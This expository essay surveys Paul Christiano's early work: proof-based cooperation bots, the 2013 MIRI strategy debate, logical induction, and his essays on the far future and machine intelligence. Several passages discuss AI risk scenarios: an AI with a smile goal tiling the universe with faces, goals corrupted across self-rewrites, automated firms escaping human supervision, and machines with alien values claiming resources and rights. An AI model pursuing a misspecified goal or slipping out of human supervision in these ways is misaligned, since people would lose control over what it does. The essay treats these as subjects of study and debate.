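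FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it would lose nothing by defecting. PrudentBot therefore requires a second proof, that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It searches for this proof using stronger axioms, which include the assumption that arithmetic is consistent. It needs that assumption when its opponent is FairBot, which defects against a constant defector because it finds no proof of cooperation. Proving that no such proof exists requires assuming consistency. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and exploits the program that always cooperates. The authors looked for a sense in which some program of this type is the best possible, but ran into several obstacles.

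A real program cannot search through infinitely many proofs, but according to the paper, versions with a limit on proof length also work if the limit is high enough. Critch later proved a bounded form of Löb's theorem for this purpose. All these programs still need to read their opponent's code and prove things about it, which is hard for anything complicated.

### The October 2013 argument about strategy

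Twelve days after the Harvard talk, Yudkowsky and MIRI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, met three people who doubted MIRI's strategy: Holden Karnofsky, co-CEO of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student in computer science who had attended the April workshop; and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. Christiano did not take part, but in the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Karnofsky asks what Christiano is doing. Muehlhauser answers that Christiano is developing the probabilistic work of November 2012 and writing it up for a journal.

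Karnofsky wanted to know whether such work would directly improve how AI turns out, and whether it was attracting the right people. Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of handing results to a project that was about to destroy the world. He wanted to gather researchers who would design an AI for safety from the ground up. Muehlhauser added that technical research attracted very able people more easily than strategy research did, and that trying to build safe systems might show how hard the problem was.

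Steinhardt did not think the field regarded reflection as an important problem, and he wasn't sure mathematicians had the best skills for the work. He also thought safety could come in later in the design if researchers did more technical work on it. Amodei gave the example of a vision system built from neural networks. Nobody can tell exactly what happens inside such a system, but he did not see why an AI that used one would have to be dangerous.

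Yudkowsky was mostly happy with learned components for perception, but he wanted rigour in the parts that let an AI change itself, where errors can accumulate. To use invented numbers, if an AI rewrote itself 1,000 times, with an independent 0.1% chance of ruining its goals each time, it would have only about a 37% chance of keeping them. He granted that first-order logic is a poor fit for the outside world, and said he wanted proofs about the AI's reasoning, which could itself be probabilistic.

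According to the summary that the participants approved (MIRI, 2014), Steinhardt thought that statistical methods can be very robust and that logical ones are unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. Yudkowsky replied that 10,000 successful tests show little about a system that later becomes far more powerful. He imagined an AI whose goal is to make people smile. At first it can do so only by making them happy, but once it can produce smiling faces directly, it fills the universe with them. Steinhardt and Amodei thought that an AI with so crude a goal would be too dysfunctional to get that far. Yudkowsky said that the AI would understand the difference between smiles and happiness, and that the programmers would be the ones who had misunderstood. An AI with false beliefs makes bad predictions and can notice them, but it has no comparable way to notice that its values are wrong.

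Karnofsky thought that many of the hardest problems would be easier to solve later, with the help of better AI tools. Yudkowsky feared that there would be too little time by then, and doubted that anyone could build tools that were both that helpful and safe.

Steinhardt was right about how capable AI would be built, since the leading systems have come from statistical learning and nobody has proved them safe. But Yudkowsky's point about testing applies to statistical systems too. MIRI later told Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, that the systems it had in mind need not resemble theorem-provers any more than humans do. On that view, logic is a tool for studying self-trust, and the results may matter even if no AI ever searches for formal proofs, though somebody still has to show that they apply to AIs that work differently.

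Yudkowsky's forecast about research on values looks worse. Steinhardt argued that people would have good reason to work out how an AI can learn its goals. He first said he didn't know of anyone working on it, and Yudkowsky expected that to still be true in 30 years. Steinhardt then corrected himself and pointed to programs that infer drivers' goals from how they drive, though he granted that these programs were nowhere near solving the general problem. Less than four years later, Christiano and Amodei helped write the 2017 paper on learning from human feedback, although Yudkowsky might not count this as the work he meant.

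### From reflection to logical induction

Christiano next studied reasoners that have not worked out all the consequences of what they know. His *Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics*, which MIRI introduced in *New report* (2014), suggests a practical algorithm for giving probabilities to logical sentences and updating them on evidence. To make this feasible, he relaxed the demand for logical consistency. He also treated mathematical theories as hidden structure behind physical observations, so that an observation can be evidence for an abstract mathematical claim. He planned to explore this broader topic before returning to reflection and truth.

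*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, which grew out of work with Christiano and MIRI's Benya Fallenstein, shows a further problem with the reflection principle. A coherent system that obeys the principle must give probability zero to the claim that it is coherent and obeys a corresponding principle stated in its own language. It therefore can't gain self-trust by giving its own reliability some small probability and repeatedly conditioning on it, as had been hoped. Some weaker principle might still work.

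Philosophers have explored other solutions. Campbell-Moore calls the 2013 result interesting but prefers to keep exact self-knowledge and restate it with a truth predicate. This also has a drawback, because in one version even "the liar sentence is true or it is not" does not get probability 1. Problems arise with certainty as well as with intermediate probabilities. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) proves that a minimal set of axioms becomes inconsistent if one adds the rule that whoever is certain of something is certain of being certain. The 2013 principle avoids this inconsistency because it requires only certainty that the probability is arbitrarily close to 1.

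MIRI's main advance on these problems was logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and others published in 2016. It is an algorithm that treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence turns out to be true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. For instance, before it has time to calculate some distant digit of π, it should learn to give about 10% to the claim that the digit is a 7, because a trader could profit if the price stayed at any other level.

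*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) applies this to self-knowledge and to a version of G. Take the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents". If the price is 40 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy. If it is 60 cents, the sentence is false and they should sell. Over time the price for such sentences approaches 50 cents. This is the same answer as in 2013, but it comes from a procedure that a computer could in principle run, though far too slowly to be useful. The paper gives a theory of belief and does not explain how an agent should decide whether to build a successor.

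The cooperation result is still used. An appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses FairBot and the argument from Löb's theorem to show that two FairBots are in equilibrium, so neither player gains by switching to another program. Other recent work applies the older theorems to different problems. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) uses them to argue that some self-verification tasks stay out of reach as generative models expand. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) concerns probabilities that arithmetic can define. Tarski's theorem rules out a standard kind that gives every arithmetical truth probability 1, because defining those probabilities would also define truth. The paper looks for alternatives that arithmetic can still express.

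## What did he argue about altruism and the far future?

While he was working on reflection with MIRI, Christiano wrote Rational Altruist, a blog about how to do the most good. It is part of the early literature of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide how to help others. According to GiveWell's *The moral value of the far future* (2014), a popular idea in that movement is that most of the people anyone can help do not exist yet. Christiano accepted this idea, and between February 2013 and August 2014 he tried to work out its implications.

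### Can anyone predictably affect the far future?

Christiano found that most thoughtful people considered it unproductive to think more than a few decades ahead. The philosopher G. E. Moore had raised the same doubt in 1903, writing in *Principia Ethica* that nobody can calculate the effects of an action beyond a fairly short time.

Christiano argues in *We can probably influence the far future* (2014) that people can probably do this without predicting which actions will matter. If there is a good chance that people will someday have an opportunity to influence the long run predictably, then anything that makes them more capable at that time, such as money invested now, already has a predictable long-term effect.

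As a made-up example, a donor has $1 million that would do 100 units of good if spent today. Invested for 30 years at 5% a year after inflation, it grows to about $4.3 million. There is a 10% chance that by then somebody has found a reliable way to influence the long run that does 1,000 units of good per $1 million. Otherwise the money does no good. On average, investing does about 430 units of good, even though the donor has no idea what the opportunity will be.

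The case for saving money to give later assumes that whoever controls it in 30 years still wants what the donor wanted. If the chance of that is below about 23%, spending today is better. Knowledge and influence carry the same risk, because they are useful to people with other aims too.

Ten days after that essay, Christiano (2014) suggested in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* where the opportunity might come from. The distribution of wealth 1,000 years ago has had little predictable effect on today's world. One reason is that owners struggle to find managers who share their values exactly, so control of a fortune shifts a little with each generation. Christiano thought this weak control over successors was a quirk of human biology, which we inherited from evolution and barely understand. People will understand the machines they design much better. Whoever holds resources soon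 after human-level AI arrives might therefore keep shaping events for a very long time. He stressed that he was not saying this would be good.

The argument also assumes that a benefit does not matter less merely because it comes later. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a benefit 1,000 years away would count for about 1/21,000 of the same benefit today, so the far future would hardly matter. Christiano wrote about discounting separately in *Four flavors of time-discounting*.

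Holden Karnofsky was more cautious about the far future. In the version of the GiveWell post that Open Philanthropy published, he considered Bostrom's claim that the number of people who might live in space outweighs every other moral consideration. He saw no obvious flaw in the claim and gave it some weight, but thought it relied too much on speculation to dominate his thinking. Christiano's argument from capacity needs less speculation, but it still depends on an estimate of the chance that a real opportunity will ever come, and Christiano had no data for that estimate.

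In *The best reason to give later* (June 2013), Christiano made a more modest case for waiting to donate. He observed that the best charities a donor can identify in a few years will quite likely be better than the best ones this year. This argument applies even to donors who care only about people alive now. In *Influencing the far future* (2013), an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he considered which activities improve the very long run, starting by sorting the broad ways in which present actions might do so.

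He thought speeding up technology might be one of the most efficient ways to make the world richer, though he admitted he had little quantitative evidence. People kept telling him that markets already pay for useful inventions. In *Altruism and profit* he replied that the arguments for this were too weak to justify ignoring profitable projects, but that the question was empirical and he was unsure of the answer. The usual economic argument for his view is that inventors capture only part of the benefit they create.

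Other posts, such as *The efficiency of modern philanthropy*, concern charity itself. A later post proposes "certificates of impact". Anyone who does a good deed could issue and sell a certificate for it, and buyers would treat owning the certificate as equivalent to doing the deed themselves.

### Who will make the future good?

Building capacity helps only if the people who inherit it use it well. Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, compared two reasons to hope they will. One is that people will look after their own interests and bargain with each other, which produces a world that is good to live in. The other is that some people will care about the world as a whole and work to improve it. Someone who believes the first should worry about markets and governments, while someone who believes the second should worry more about what future people will value and how much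 influence the altruists among them will have.

Christiano put more weight on the second. He thought that a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good, and that self-interest gives people little reason to create new people or make sure they can be happy. A selfish civilisation might spend nearly all its resources on automation that experiences nothing, or fill up with minds that crave survival but feel no joy. He guessed that altruists would create most of the value in the future even if they controlled only 1% of the resources. That would require them to do at least 99 times as much good per unit of resources as everyone else does on average. He called his thinking on this point "mostly vague hand-waving".

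Christiano argued that anyone who cares about the future has the same reasons to survive and gather resources, whatever they want the resources for. He was replying to the common assumption that evolution rewards selfishness and will eventually eliminate all other motives. If one person wants a universe of happy people and another wants a universe full of copies of himself, the first will not just make people happy while the second takes over. Both will expand, or the first will find allies to stop the second.

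Christiano gave two reasons why selection has not historically favoured patience, his word for caring about the distant future. Animals do not plan backwards from distant goals, so evolution had to give them direct drives to eat and multiply. Parents also cannot pass on their values reliably, because each child is a "very lossy" copy. He thought machine intelligence could remove both limits, and selection would then favour whoever cares most about the distant future.

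Investment is the simplest example of the effect. In another invented case, two families start with equal fortunes that earn 5% a year. One family reinvests everything. The other spends half its income, so its fortune grows at only 2.5% a year. After 200 years the patient family owns about 99% of their combined wealth, provided every generation is as patient as the first.

As for what patient people want, Christiano observed that people tend to give more public-spirited answers about the far future than about next year, and that most want to act on the values they would hold after reflection. He acknowledged that he was judging mainly from academics and intellectuals. He expected that if people with different long-term values bargained successfully, the result would be perhaps 10 times worse than his own ideal, but probably not 1,000 times worse.

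The argument moves rather quickly from patience to goodness, though, and the two are different. A fanatic who wants to impose one creed on every future generation is as patient as any philanthropist. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a paper about Christiano's essay, adds fanatics to the model and finds that a good outcome is no longer guaranteed. It also questions whether people with good values would succeed in making the future go well even if they had most of the influence.

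A commenter on *Why might the future be good?* found three more assumptions in it: humans will build agents with stable long-term goals fairly soon, they will pass their own altruistic values on to those agents, and the agents will be able to hold out against competitors that plan less carefully but work more efficiently. Christiano thought that short-sighted competitors would lose in the long run unless they first won some irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else. But he conceded that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence, and that he had not dealt with this. He put the chance that people would handle it above 50%, but not as high as 90%.

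### Should altruists spread their values?

In *Against moral advocacy* (June 2013), Christiano argued against trying to change society's long-term values, even though promoting deliberate altruism seems natural if it creates most of the value. Examples of such attempts include making people care more about animals, God or their ancestors in the hope that the change lasts. He thought success was far-fetched and would not be particularly desirable even if it were possible.

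He expected people who reflect to mostly end up with reasonable values, because he thought the range of human values was not very broad. The 2012 proposal relied on a similar hope when it left moral questions to an emulated person's later reflection. He also felt more attached to the values he had from being human than to those from his upbringing, so other people's moral views did not seem very foreign to him. He cared about cooperation too, since groups campaigning for rival values may cancel each other out and leave everyone poorer. He still thought it worthwhile to make altruism more common sooner, but mostly because this might make disasters less likely in the meantime.

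Baumann, in *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* (2017), replied that altruistic values are almost never exact opposites. Nobody wants to minimize total welfare, so a campaign for wider compassion does little harm to other groups. Advocacy also gives people arguments to think about, which should help everyone who wants to reach their own considered view. And its effects don't have to last for centuries to matter, because new altruists can help shape important technologies within decades. Baumann still thought shaping technology directly might be more effective, if anyone could find a reliable way to do it.

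Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, made the fuller case in 2018. He favoured widening the "moral circle", the set of beings whose welfare people take seriously, over AI alignment as a way to improve the far future. His main concern was minds that people might not recognise as minds, such as a sophisticated program that mines asteroids and can suffer but has no face to show it. Powerful beings have always used weaker ones for labour, experiments and entertainment, and he saw little reason to expect them to stop. As a rough intuition, he put the chance that the moral circle will never reach all sentient beings at between 5% and 30%. He thought the future might contain enough suffering to bring its expected value close to zero, in which case keeping civilisation going is worth much less than Christiano supposed.

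Anthis granted that technical research is probably easier than changing people's attitudes, which he considered the best argument against his position. A commenter pointed out that Christians, libertarians and nationalists could all use the same reasoning to promote their own values before AI makes change impossible, and that it would be very bad if everybody did. Anthis largely agreed, though his essay had already argued that very few people are deeply attached to a small moral circle. Another commenter thought that universal concern might not be necessary, because if even a tenth of future people care about digital minds, the rest can probably accommodate them without giving up much.

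Baumann and Anthis respond well to the charge that all advocacy is a zero-sum contest, but they do less to show that advocacy is needed. If people would come to care about digital minds after reflecting, advocacy only speeds this up, and if they would not, it looks more like the contest Christiano wanted to avoid. The case for advocacy is therefore strongest if people's conclusions depend on where they start, as Anthis believed, or if someone makes permanent decisions before people have reflected.

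### Should preventing catastrophe come first?

Christiano concluded in February 2013 that, since altruism would probably win out, he was more concerned with making sure that the future "proceeds without disruptions". This is close to Bostrom's Maxipok rule, under which anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. This means extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

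*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that Maxipok can give bad advice. In its main example, terrorists have bioweapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also be more authoritarian and less diverse, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. The paper splits the effect of an action into two parts:

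change in expected value = (Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b)

P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if people avoid it. The subscript x stands for the action and b for doing nothing in particular. If K_b is 1, the world government adds 0.01 through the first part and subtracts 0.05 through the second, for a net loss of 0.04, but maxipok includes only the 0.01 gain.

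The rule would be safe if nearly every future were either close to worthless or close to ideal, because then little would matter except which kind people got. One argument for this, which resembles Christiano's, is that people tire of spending money on themselves, so as they grow immensely rich, they could end up using most of their resources to do good even if they only weakly want to. *Beyond Existential Risk* answers that some selfish wants never run out, such as the wish to live as long as possible, and that people who want to do good may be wrong about what is good and, for example, build endless temples. A dictator might avoid hearing moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* compares humanity to a ship looking for a small, distant island, which it is unlikely to reach unless the crew can navigate and want to go there.

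Christiano's estimate supports the paper's argument more than his conclusion does. A future that falls short of his ideal by a factor of 10 has lost 90% of the possible value. Raising that future's value from 10% to 11% of the ideal would be worth about as much as cutting the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. He could still prefer to prevent disasters if he thought improving the values of a surviving civilisation was much harder, and *Against moral advocacy* suggests he thought so.

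The paper's case also depends on whether anything short of catastrophe has permanent effects. According to the paper, a permanent "lock-in" of values or institutions this century is at least as likely as extinction. AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because they can copy themselves exactly and check the copies against stored originals. This is close to what Christiano wrote about AI and wealth in 2014. Settlers in other star systems might also be able to hold their territory against much stronger attackers, so an early division of space could last. The paper recommends postponing irreversible decisions, for example with a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and spreading power more widely before anyone makes them. It shows convincingly that catastrophe should not be the only concern, but it is less clear how much anyone can do about a lock-in.

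### Three impacts of machine intelligence

In *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, dated August 23, 2014, Christiano described what he expected from human-level AI, which he thought had more than a one-in-five chance of arriving in his lifetime. Some copies give the year as 2013, but the essay mentions the video *Humans Need Not Apply*, which came out in August 2014. He thought growth would speed up, wages would fall, and human values would no longer be the only ones shaping the future. He credited many of the points to Carl Shulman and Robin Hanson.

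He expected growth to become at least ten times faster, so that four years might bring more change than the previous 200. His first argument is about research. Suppose a year of work halves the cost of running AI researchers. The same money then buys twice as much research, so the next halving takes six months, the one after that takes three, and progress becomes infinite within another year. *Three impacts of machine intelligence* calls this a stereotyped story that will break down at some point, because new ideas get harder to find. If each halving took twice as much work as the last, for instance, every halving would still take a year. Christiano expected the breakdown to come only far beyond human level, but left the reasons for another post.

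Even without new technology, an economy in which robots build robots could grow much faster than one that relies on human workers, who take years to grow up. History also makes such fast growth less surprising. Around 10,000 years ago, the economy took more than 1,500 years to double. In the 17th century it took about 150 years, and in the 20th about 15. Christiano did not trust this trend as a forecast, and noted that growth had stopped accelerating in the previous 50 years or so.

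He considered the fall in wages the most certain of the three. Automation has not put humans out of work so far, but horses were useful for pulling carriages until engines replaced them. Once machines can do everything as well as people, most people will not work, and he hoped they would live well from owning some of the machines. He expected wages to start falling, unevenly, long before that. As of late 2026, the world economy is not growing ten times as fast as before, and most adults still work for a living.

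A commenter objected that investors did not seem to believe this. Interest rates on 30-year government bonds were low, which suggested that markets expected slow growth. One reply was that markets are bad at pricing such distant events, since traders get almost no feedback and must tie up their money for decades. The first commenter answered that most of the value of shares also lies far in the future, so if markets cannot judge the far future, they cannot price much at all.

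Christiano was least sure of the third impact but cared about it most. Human wishes are almost the only force that pushes the future in a deliberate direction, and he thought this was a good reason for optimism. Companies have goals too, but a company like PepsiCo is a group of people legally bound to serve other people. An automated PepsiCo might pursue profit with no human in charge. People could try to supervise such firms, but he doubted that some of the world's 7 billion humans could manage the equivalent of 7 trillion knowledge workers. He thought most people would not much mind if machines with alien values held resources, and the machines might argue persuasively that they deserved rights.

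He thought regulation or cooperation among researchers was more likely to prevent this change than the other two, because people would have to give up much less to prevent it. But he no longer assumed that patient human values would win. He feared that our descendants would instead maximize "some uninteresting values" that people had given them because those values were useful at the time and easy to specify.
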